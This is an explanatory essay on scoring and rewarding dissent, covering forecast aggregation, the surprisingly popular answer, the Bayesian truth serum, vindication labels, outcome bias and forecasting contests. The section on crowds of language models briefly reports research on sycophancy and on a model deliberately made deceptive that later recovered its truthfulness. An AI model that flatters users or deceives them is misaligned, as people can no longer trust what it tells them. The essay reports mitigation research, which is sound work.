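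| Group with Dan | 42.5% | 72.5% | 79.7 |

Dan is the worst forecaster in the group, yet he contributes 4.7 points. He helps most on the question where the others are badly wrong, and the quadratic score penalises large errors most heavily.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers forecast current events. The plain average of 420 regular forecasters' predictions scored 83.7 over 104 events. When the researchers dropped everyone with a negative contribution and weighted the others by their contributions, the score rose to 88.3, closing about 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past accuracy did worse than the plain average. Forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so a good individual record may mostly reflect easy questions.

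In that test, the weights for each event came from all the other events, including later ones. A fairer test used only earlier events to predict 90 new ones, and the weighted average beat the plain one on 71 of them. Budescu and Chen report a 39% improvement, though their average scores (83.6 and 87.9) imply about 26%. When they applied the method to professional forecasts of inflation in Europe, the gain was only 7%. For economic growth, both averages did worse than giving every outcome the same probability.

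Like Dan, 15 of the 76 forecasters in the inflation data had positive contributions even though they scored worse on average than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability. Their contributions were small and intermittent over the years. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran for several years. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research group, it works best when forecasters have had training or work in teams.

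Contribution scores are a flawed way to credit dissent because a dissenter's score can fall when someone else agrees with him. Suppose a fifth member, Eve, makes the same forecasts as Dan. The group's score rises to 80.3, but Dan's contribution falls from 4.7 points to 0.6, because Eve's forecasts would remain if he were removed. Removing both of them would lower the group's score by 5.3 points. A company that paid for contributions would therefore give Dan a reason to keep his evidence to himself.

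### The shared-information problem

Averaging can also count shared information more than once, and better weights don't fully fix this. Suppose ten thermostats all pass a public test. Nine engineers then each test ten other units in private, and each finds two that overheat. Altogether, 18 of 100 units have overheated, or 18%. But each engineer has seen only 20 units, two of which overheated, so each estimates 10%. The group's average is also 10%, because it counts the public test nine times.

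More engineers wouldn't help. If they all got the same results, the average would stay at 10% while the pooled evidence approached 20%. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives the expected error of the average as

(1 − *pw*)(*s* − θ)

where *p* is the share of the group with private evidence, *w* is the weight those people give it, *s* is what the common evidence suggests and θ is the truth. If the true rate is 20%, the engineers' average is too low by (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 percentage points. If only a third of the group had tested any units, it would be too low by nearly 17. Excluding the people without private evidence therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the error, because the experts also count the common evidence. This is bad for dissenters, whose evidence is often the part that the others haven't seen.

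One remedy is to ask people what they expect others to estimate, which helps to separate common evidence from private evidence. Peker instead pays everyone according to the accuracy of the group's average, which gives people with private evidence a reason to exaggerate it. In Peker's experiment, people predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone saw the same ten sample flips, and experts saw ten more. Suppose a group of five has one expert, the common flips include four heads and the expert's own flips include six. The expert expects 50 heads and the others say 40, so the expert has to say 90 to bring the average up to 50. Experts in the experiment did exaggerate on average.

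Paying Dan for his contribution would have the same effect. He can't change the score the group would get without him, so he does best by moving the group's average towards what he believes. A contribution score therefore isn't a proper scoring rule for the individual, even when it's calculated using one.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Contribution scores also need a series of forecasts with known outcomes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for a single question, even one whose answer nobody will check. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

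Prelec and colleagues' main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. Prelec and colleagues explain the method by imagining two possible worlds. In the real one, 60% of people say yes, while 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. In this setup, people know both percentages but not which world they live in.

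Suppose both worlds seem equally likely at first. People who lean towards yes treat their own leaning as evidence, and by Bayes' rule they put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. They then expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. People who lean towards no put the chance at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and expect 66% to say yes.

| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
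| Prediction by the 60% who say yes | 78% | 22% |
| Prediction by the 40% who say no | 66% | 34% |
| Average prediction | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Actual answers | 60% | 40% |

More people answered "no" than people predicted, so "no" wins, although most people said yes. The correct answer gets more votes in the world where it's correct than in the world where it's wrong. Anyone who thinks either world is possible will predict a share between the two, and so will underestimate the correct answer's share.

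Over 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals, the largest for any topic, and 14% on general knowledge. Every state capital question asked about the state's most populous city, which leads people to make the kind of mistake the method corrects. On the 290 questions for which the researchers also measured people's confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

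The surprisingly popular rule also helped with the shared-information problem. Art professionals judged whether paintings had a market price above $30,000. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and each allowed for it. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from half to about a quarter.

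### A score for honest answers

The method depends on honest answers and honest predictions. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, is a score designed to encourage both. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, restate it. If *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the shares of people who gave each of *m* answers, *g*₁ to *g*ₘ are the group's predictions of those shares (combined by a geometric mean) and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are one person's own predictions, then that person's score for giving answer *k* is

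log(*a*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *a*₁ log(*p*₁ / *a*₁) + … + *a*ₘ log(*p*ₘ / *a*ₘ)

The first term rewards surprisingly popular answers. The rest is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. With natural logarithms, people who say no to the Philadelphia question score 0.42 and those who say yes score −0.28.

People don't know which world they're in, so even those who lean towards yes do better by saying so. They can expect 0.02 from the first term if they answer yes and −0.33 if they switch to no. Someone who leans towards no can expect 0.17 for answering no and −0.12 for switching to yes.

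Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the group is large and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which states of the world are likely, though whoever calculates the scores needn't know those beliefs. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true state of opinion is fixed, and that people with different evidence make different predictions about the group. The assumption of shared starting beliefs looks doubtful for a forum where two camps have read different newspapers for years.

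Honesty is only one of the equilibria. On a yes-or-no question, if everyone gave the opposite of their real answer and predicted the others' answers accordingly, they would score as high as an honest group. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero.

### Trolls, lone experts and questions of value

Suppose the thermostat team's company asks 100 employees whether it's acceptable to sell a product that will overheat in one home in a thousand. Forty say no, and on average the employees predicted that 20 would. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer, but that doesn't make it correct, because the employees may agree on every fact and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The company has still learned that the objection is twice as common as people thought, which is useful, and the truth serum may encourage people to admit that they object. A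 contribution score can't help, because no outcome will settle the question.

Coordinated voters can change the result without changing their votes. In the Philadelphia example, suppose that 18 of the 60 people who say yes agree to predict that only 1% will say yes. The average prediction falls from 73.2% to 59.3%, just below the actual 60%, so "yes" wins. Prelec and colleagues recommend the truth serum to discourage this. Each of the 18 would lose about 2.0 points for the bad prediction and gain only 0.8 because their answer would seem more surprising. But trolls who want to wreck the vote may not care about points.

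The method also has trouble with a lone expert. Suppose that 99 employees think the relay is safe and one technician knows that it isn't. If the 99 each predict that 2% will say "unsafe", allowing for a few worriers, then the actual 1% is lower than predicted and the method picks "safe". If they all predict 0%, it picks "unsafe", but it would do the same if the one dissenter were a troll who said "unsafe" for fun. A single dissenting vote carries almost no information when the rest of the group has no idea what the voter knows. The method works on the Philadelphia question because many people know about Harrisburg and expect to be outvoted.

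The technician does better under contribution scores, but only once the outcome is known. If the other 99 put the chance of a fault at 10%, the technician puts it at 100%, and the relay fails, including the technician's forecast raises the group's score from 19.0 to 20.6. A troll could get the same credit for one lucky guess, but probably wouldn't keep guessing right over many forecasts.

### Crowds of language models

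If nobody knows the answer, the surprisingly popular rule still picks one. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on groups of five language models, each of which answered every question 25 times. On questions about events after the models' training, all the ways of combining answers did about as well as guessing. On a small set of expert-level questions, picking the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80% of the time. It did no better than chance on the other sets, so reversing the rule isn't a general fix.

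Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain that the rule needs a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake, and that groups of language models rarely include such a minority. Their models tended to make the same mistakes. Agreement between some pairs was as high as 0.35, where 0 is chance, even when the question was a string of random characters followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between models can therefore look like knowledge even when a question has no right answer. The models were open ones well behind today's best, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors become more alike as models improve.

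The rule can fail even when models make their mistakes independently. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that, by their measure, it still does worse on average than majority voting. They estimate the predictions from how often the models have agreed before. In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied at 2–2. The two reliable models always agree, so each makes the other's vote predictable, which raises the predicted vote for the right answer to 2.33. The right answer gets only 2 votes, fewer than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong one.

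Ai and colleagues' method is based on what the predictions would have been if the models had given different answers. With the four strongest models they used, it was more accurate than majority voting on all three datasets, but only by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

The truth serum has done better as a training reward. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They had a small model answer each true-or-false question 64 times after a user had stated an opinion, and treated the answers as a crowd. On 100 test questions, training cut the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%, and raised accuracy when a user had stated one from 80% to 93%. The training never used the correct answers. It rewards answers that reflect the model's own beliefs, so it can't be relied on to correct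 false ones.

A simpler score that also gives rarer answers more reward, but doesn't require predictions, worked about as well. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from the extra reward for rarity. In two of their training runs, the model collapsed into giving one answer to everything. Once the predictions match as well, every answer scores zero, and the reward no longer pushes the model to give differing answers.

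Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict what others will say:

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

After further training, a model that had been deliberately made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model doing the predicting was about 60 times smaller. The score can reward an expert in a minority, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But it gives no reward for information that doesn't affect anyone else's answer. If the technician reports that the relay clicks twice and none of the other answers depends on the relay, the report earns zero.

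## Being proved right later

The technician's report about the relay received no points under that last score. But if relays start sticking in January and leave customers' heating on, everyone will know that the technician was right. A dissenter is vindicated when later events or evidence show that they were right. Vindication is an attractive measure because it doesn't depend on whether anybody liked the objection at the time.

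A company could turn vindication into a label for training software in five steps:

1. Record each objection on the day someone makes it, along with the decision it opposes.
2. Fix what would prove it right, such as "at least 1% of units overheat within 90 days of the launch".
3. Wait.
4. Label the objection as vindicated or not.
5. Train a classifier on the objections and their labels, so that it can score new objections as they arrive.

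The second step matters because a warehouse fire would vindicate an objection recorded only as "this launch will be a disaster". Even famous vindications are often partial. Copernicus was right that the planets go around the sun, but Miller points out that much of the rest of his theory was wrong, including its claim that planets move in uniform circular motion. Copernicus also couldn't explain why the earth seems to stand still, or why the stars don't appear to shift as it moves. Miller concludes that Copernicus speculated correctly but didn't know. A label should therefore apply to one specific claim, and it doesn't show by itself whether the person had good reasons for making that claim.

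### Counting hits

Suppose a company makes 100 decisions and 10 of them turn out badly. One employee objects to everything, while another objects to five decisions and is right about three:

| | Objections | Vindicated | Hit rate | Bad decisions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual objector | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Careful objector | 5 | 3 | 60% | 7 |

A habitual objector has more vindications than a careful one but a lower hit rate, the share of objections that prove right. The hit rate is clearly the better measure here, since nobody can learn anything from a person who objects every time. But it favors people who hardly ever object. If 10% of decisions turn out to be wrong, someone who objects to a single decision at random has a 10% chance of a perfect record.

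Luck can also produce a record as good as the careful objector's. A person who objects to five of the 100 decisions at random has only a 0.7% chance of being right about three or more. But if 100 employees do this, there's a 49% chance that at least one of them will be right that often, and that employee may well get a reputation for foresight.

### A good warning that usually doesn't come true

Both measures treat an objection as a prediction that something *will* go wrong, but many good objections only claim that the risk is higher than the group thinks. Suppose an engineer thinks the thermostats have a 20% chance of causing a fire, the rest of the team thinks 5%, and the engineer is right about the odds. A fire would cost the company $1 million. A month of extra testing would prevent the fire and cost $100,000.

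If the chance of a fire is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 and testing isn't worth the money, but at 20% the expected loss rises to $200,000 and testing is worth it. The engineer's warning therefore saves the company $100,000 on average, even though there would have been no fire four times out of five.

If the company awards one point for a hit and deducts one for a miss, the engineer can expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points for speaking up and zero for keeping quiet. More generally, if a hit earns *a* points and a miss costs *b*, speaking up pays only when the probability of disaster is above

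*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the reward for being right equals the penalty for being wrong, dissenters can expect to gain by speaking up only when they think the danger is more than 50% likely, so the rule silences everyone who sees a serious but unlikely danger. Testing is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 10%, and the company would have to make the reward nine times the penalty to match that threshold. The next decision will have different costs and need a different ratio.

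Using a classifier can lead to the same mistake. If it trains on thousands of warnings like the engineer's, it may correctly learn that about 20% of them come true. But a moderator who keeps only the objections that score above 0.5 will discard all of these warnings. It is more useful to compare the 20% with the 5% chance that the group gave the warning.

### Forecasters who call the big one

The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning the International Monetary Fund in 2006 about a housing bust and a severe recession. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) lists some of his later forecasts. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. This doesn't settle how good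 a forecaster Roubini is, because a list of someone's worst forecasts is as selective as a list of their best ones.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of *poor* judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. According to NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to the latest signal predict them more often and are sometimes right.

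Suppose, for example, that launches bring 500 support requests on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Before each launch, a small pilot gives an estimate of the number, with an error whose standard deviation is also 100. If the requests and the errors both follow bell curves, the best forecast is halfway between 500 and the pilot's estimate. When the estimate is 800, a careful forecaster predicts 650 and a credulous one predicts 800.

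If a crisis means more than 700 requests, the credulous forecaster has a 69% chance of predicting one when a launch is going to bring 750, and the careful forecaster has a 7% chance. But the credulous forecaster's typical error is 100 requests, compared with 71 for the careful one, and at least 70% of the credulous forecaster's crisis predictions are false alarms.

After a pilot estimate of 800, the careful forecaster would put the chance of a crisis at 24%, so they aren't ignoring the danger. The single number 650 doesn't show this, which is another reason to ask dissenters for probabilities.

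Denrell and Fang took their professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists. According to Keohane, they used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted outcomes as extreme if they were 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, was off by an average of 41.5% across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. These figures accompany an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), which also reports that people in the laboratory whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors.

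Sung Won Sohn came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting high inflation when most economists expected it to fall. Sohn had visited a clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and figured that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions aren't a sign of competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. That seems too strong as a general rule. Two hits mean little from someone who makes bold predictions all the time. But if 10% of the company's decisions go wrong and somebody has objected exactly twice, the chance of being right both times by luck is only about 1%. The survey data also cover just three years, and the analyst with six hits is only one person.

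Another reason not to dismiss people like Sohn is that a forecaster with a poor overall record can still make the group's average more accurate by erring in a different direction from everyone else, as Budescu and Chen's contribution scores show. So Denrell and Fang's result is good evidence against putting the person who called the last crisis in charge of predicting the next one, but it doesn't show that the group would have been better off without that person's forecast.

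### Looking only after a disaster

Organisations often ask who was right only after something has gone badly wrong. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes to show what this does. One forecaster makes perfect use of the available information. An "extremist" makes the same forecast and then adds 2.5 standard deviations to it every time:

| | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
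| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is almost four times worse overall but looks better to anyone who examines only the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by what happened is enough to bias the evaluation. Forecasters who expect this kind of evaluation also have a reason to exaggerate.

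People who give sensible forecasts can suffer badly for them. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which had already been reduced to two years.

Lerch and colleagues point out that sorting cases by the *forecast* avoids the bias. The company should collect every case in which the engineer gave a 20% chance of fire and check whether a fire broke out in about a fifth of them, instead of asking what the engineer said before each fire.

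### Warnings that never get a fair label

A warning that people listen to can prevent the event that would have proved it right. Suppose employees give 20 correct warnings. The company fixes the faults behind 12 of them and ignores the other eight, which come true. If only actual harm counts as proof, the 12 successful warnings look like false alarms, and the employees' hit rate is 40% instead of 100%.

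These labels would be very poor training data. The company probably acted on the 12 warnings with the clearest evidence, so a classifier could learn to treat clear evidence as a sign of a bad objection. Leaving out the warnings that people acted on avoids the false labels, but it also removes the best examples from the training data.

The thermostat team can sometimes get a label anyway by testing the claim directly. If it postpones the launch because of the relay, it can run units from the same batch in a laboratory until they fail, or open them up and inspect them. This works well for a faulty part, but it's much harder to test a warning that a merger would drive away the best staff, because nobody can carry out a cancelled merger to see what would have happened.

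Objections that people keep to themselves have no labels either. Suppose ten people on each of two teams notice a fault. All ten report it on the first team, but only one dares to on the second. The vindication counts are then ten and one, which makes it seem as if the second team had less to worry about. The one person who spoke up may also be unusually stubborn or secure in their job, and a classifier would learn what good dissent looks like from people like that. Letting people file objections anonymously would recover some of the missing ones, but then nobody could build a track record.

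Some disputes have no outcome to wait for, such as whether it's acceptable for one home in a thousand to overheat. Values also enter disputes that look factual. Miller notes that the conventional 5% significance threshold puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a substance is harmful, and that in some contexts people could legitimately accept 7%. Suppose a safety test comes out at 6%, and one scientist wants to warn the public but another doesn't. If the substance later proves harmful, that vindicates the warning but doesn't show which threshold was the better policy.

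### How long to wait

A correct objection can take years to be proved right. If 20 of 100 objections are correct and events confirm half of the remaining correct ones every five years, about five will have been confirmed after two years. A company that labels all the others as wrong at that point will mislabel about 15 correct objections, three times as many as it has recognised. Marking unconfirmed objections as open would be better, but the classifier would then have to learn mostly from objections that were settled quickly, which may be the shallowest ones.

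Researchers who study citations have measured something similar in science. They call a paper that gets little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular a "sleeping beauty". In 2015, Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a score for this, the beauty coefficient. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations a paper receives in year *t* after publication, and its citations peak in year *T*, they draw a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak:

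ℓₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*_T − *c*₀) × *t* / *T*

The score adds up how far the paper falls below this line:

*B* = (ℓ₀ − *c*₀) / max(1, *c*₀) + … + (ℓ_T − *c*_T) / max(1, *c*_T)

A paper whose citations rise steadily to the peak scores zero. One that gets no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 citations in year 10 scores 90.

Ke and colleagues calculated the coefficient for more than 22 million papers. They found a continuous range with no natural line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so the rate of delayed recognition depends on the cutoff chosen. The score isn't a direct measure of vindicated dissent. A paper may be recognized late because other scientists lacked the equipment to use it, even if nobody disagreed with it. And a paper that is still rarely cited when the data end can't be distinguished from one that will never be recognized.

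Court dissents can take even longer to be proved right. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, with only John Marshall Harlan dissenting. The Court rejected segregation in public schools 58 years later. In 1918 it struck down a federal law against child labor. It overruled that decision in 1941 and praised Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent.

Such cases are famous partly because they're unusual. The Court has overruled only a few hundred of its decisions in more than two centuries, while its justices have written many thousands of dissents. Even when the Court later adopts a dissenter's view, that doesn't vindicate the dissenter in the same way as a relay catching fire. By 1941, every justice who had decided the 1918 case had left the Court. Holmes's view won in the sense that later judges, who can also be wrong, agreed with it.

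### Judging an old objection when the result is known

Waiting also makes it harder to judge whether an objection was reasonable when the dissenter made it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

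The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and the rest were tied.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed an effect of 0.64, so telling judges to ignore the result probably won't be enough.

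The engineer who correctly gave a 20% chance of fire will therefore seem foolish four times out of five. Even a dissenter who turns out to be right may not get full credit, because of a related effect, hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew an event's outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who didn't. After a fire, the rest of the team may sincerely believe they saw it coming too.

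Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence when the decision maker knew something the judge doesn't. If the technician can't explain what sounds wrong with the relay, and the relay then fails, the failure is some evidence that the technician could hear a fault. Outcomes can also improve people's estimates for similar decisions in future. The bias arises when judges already know everything the decision maker knew and still let the outcome change their rating.

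### Ulcers and quasicrystals

Defenders of scientific dissent often cite the case of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, argued that a bacterium caused most of them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

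The other story is about Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist who found in 1982 that a metal alloy scattered electrons in a pattern with tenfold symmetry, which crystallographers believed no crystal could produce. The head of his research group asked him to leave the group. Other laboratories later confirmed the finding, which led crystallographers to change their definition of a crystal. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011 for discovering what are now called quasicrystals.

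Persisting in the face of ridicule is a weaker sign of good dissent than it seems, because those who persist and are wrong win no prizes and few people remember them. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each reject a textbook claim and ten of them are right. Nine of those ten keep going despite ridicule, and so do 594 of the 990 who are wrong. Anyone who studies only the ten successes will find that 90% of them were persistent. But of all 603 persistent dissenters, only about 1.5% are right, compared with 1% of the whole group.

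*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of selection that produce this sort of error. People look only at successes, and the few they see may have been chosen because they share some feature. Histories of dissent could easily involve both kinds, because a ridiculed genius makes a better story than one whose colleagues were quickly convinced. A classifier trained on such histories would learn the style of an embattled outsider, which cranks also have.

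There's also some direct evidence that persistence can be a bad sign. Beshears and Milkman studied stock analysts whose forecast of a company's earnings was far from the consensus and turned out to be wrong. These analysts then adjusted their next forecasts less than other analysts did, which on average made those forecasts less accurate. If they had held out because of private information, their forecasts should have been more accurate.

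Having been proved right before isn't a reliable guide either. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was one of the fiercest critics of quasicrystals. By the time he died in 1994, most of the field accepted quasicrystals and his was the dissenting view.

Marshall, Warren and Shechtman seem to stand apart because they had evidence others could check, such as tissue samples full of bacteria and photographs of scattered electrons. An open-minded reviewer in 1984 could have seen that both claims were worth testing without knowing that either would lead to a prize.

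### Writing the odds down first

The best version of a vindication label would record probabilities instead of a yes or no, before anyone knows the outcome. The dissenter and the rest of the group would each give a probability for the same precisely worded event, assuming the plan goes ahead. The company would then score every forecast with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe.

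Here is how the employees with 100 decisions would do on the quadratic score, where 100 is perfect:

| | Probability of a bad result | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual objector | 90% every time | 27.0 |
| Rest of the company | 10% every time | 91.0 |
| Careful objector | 60% for five decisions, 7% for the others | 92.3 |

The habitual objector no longer benefits from having been "right" ten times. The careful objector scores better, but the seven bad decisions they missed count against them, because keeping quiet is treated as a forecast of low risk.

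The rule is also fair to the engineer on average. If there is no fire, the engineer's 20% forecast scores 96 and the group's 5% forecast scores 99.75, so the engineer falls 3.75 points behind. If there is a fire, the engineer comes out 26.25 points ahead. If the true risk is 20%, the engineer leads by an average of 2.25 points per launch.

But this lead takes a long time to become visible. After ten such launches, the engineer still has a 38% chance of being behind the group, despite having given exactly the right odds every time. Few companies launch enough thermostats to rule out luck by the usual standard of two standard errors, since the expected lead would take about 114 launches to get that large.

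Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many questions. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a large geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, partly by putting its most accurate members into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their success doesn't seem to have been mainly luck. *Book Review* (2016), a discussion of Tetlock's book on them, reports that accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of the superforecasters kept that status. In the newspaper survey, by contrast, the economist who came first for 2005 had been near the bottom in the previous two rounds.

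A company can do the same on a smaller scale by breaking a big objection into parts. Along with the chance of a fire, the engineer could forecast how many of the next 200 test units will overheat, whether the supplier will admit to changing the part, and how many customers will complain in the first week. The company would know most of the answers within weeks. An engineer who forecasts these well may still be bad at predicting fires, but the results are better evidence about the engineer's judgment than a single launch that happened to go well.

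Somebody should also judge the reasoning while the outcome is still unknown. A few people who don't work on the launch could read the objection and the team's reply, rate how well the evidence supports each, and seal their ratings. They would still make the usual mistakes in judging arguments, but a later fire couldn't influence their ratings. If the ratings predicted the forecast scores across many objections, the company would have some evidence that its judges can recognise a good argument. The sealed rating may be the only score available for disputes about values and for warnings that the company heeded and can't test.

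## How prizes for standing out change what people say

Suppose the company scores everyone's forecasts with a proper scoring rule and gives a prize to whoever scores best. The rule then no longer encourages honesty. An honest forecast maximizes a person's expected score, but people can often improve their chances of beating everyone else by giving a forecast they don't believe.

Most real forecasting has this problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that, outside laboratories, organisers rarely pay forecasters by score, partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments. Even the Good Judgment Project reserved "superforecaster" status for its top 2%.

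Contests like these are the clearest model of manufactured contrarianism, which is disagreement that people produce or exaggerate because somebody rewards it. The organisers usually mean to reward only accuracy, but they also get exaggerated disagreement.

### How far a contestant exaggerates

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, calculate the size of the exaggeration. Suppose a very large number of people forecast how many support requests a launch will bring. They all know from past launches that the number follows a bell curve with mean μ and precision ν, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Each person also has a private signal *s*, such as the result of their own small pilot, which equals the true number plus a random error with precision τ. Whoever comes closest to the true number wins.

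An honest forecast is a weighted average of the signal and the mean:

honest forecast = [τ / (τ + ν)] × *s* + [ν / (τ + ν)] × μ

In such a large contest, some rivals will be very close to the true number wherever it falls. The value of a forecast *c* therefore depends on how likely *c* is to be right and on how many rivals would share the prize if it were:

expected prize = (chance that the truth is *c*, given *s*) / (density of rivals at *c* if the truth is *c*)

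The top line is a bell curve that peaks at the honest forecast. It is flat at the peak, so a small move away from the honest forecast barely lowers it. The bottom line starts to fall as soon as the contestant moves further from μ, because rivals also give some weight to μ and their forecasts tend to cluster around it. A small exaggeration therefore always benefits the contestant when everyone else is honest.

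Of course, the rivals can work this out too. If they all put a weight of *C* on their signals, a contestant's best reply is to use the weight

τ / [τ + ν − τ(1 − *C*)² / *C*²]

In equilibrium, nobody wants to change their weight, so this expression must equal *C*. The condition simplifies to (1 − *C*)τ = *C*²ν, and its positive solution is

*C* = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

The contest weight *C* is always greater than the honest weight. Rearranging the condition gives *C* / (1 − *C*) = τ / (ν*C*), whereas the honest weights have a ratio of τ / ν. The contest ratio is larger because *C* is less than 1.

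If ν = τ = 1, the mean is 0 and the signal is 10, the honest forecast is 5. The contest weight is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, so the contestant forecasts 6.18. A signal of 10 would be extremely rare with these precisions, but the weights are the same for any signal. In the earlier example of launches that usually bring 500 requests, a pilot estimate of 800 would lead to an honest forecast of 650 and a contest forecast of 685.

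If everyone else were honest, a contestant with a signal of 10 would do best to ignore past launches and forecast 10. But as rivals exaggerate too, fewer forecasts are near the mean, so the contestant gains less by moving away from it, and their forecast settles at 6.18.

### Trying to look well informed

Most people who object to a plan aren't competing for a prize, but they may care about their reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen also study forecasters who want an audience to believe they have good information. The audience compares each forecast with what happens and naively assumes that all forecasts are honest.

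A forecaster with a signal of 10 expects the true number to be about 5. The audience will be most impressed by someone whose signal was close to the truth, so the forecaster wants the audience to believe that the signal was 5. An honest person with a signal of 5 would say 2.5, so the forecaster says 2.5. In general, the forecaster gives the signal the square of the weight that an honest person would give it.

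Rewarding reputation can push people towards the consensus, while a prize for the best forecast pushes them away from it. A company that offers both might get either effect, depending on which its employees care about more.

An audience that understands the incentive won't be misled by this, but then forecasters can't convey everything they know. In one equilibrium, they say only whether the number will be above or below the mean. With ν = τ = 1, a listener who hears "above" expects a number of about 0.56, whether the forecaster's signal was 10 or 0.1. Something similar may happen in meetings when an engineer with alarming test data and a colleague with a vague worry both say they "have some concerns".

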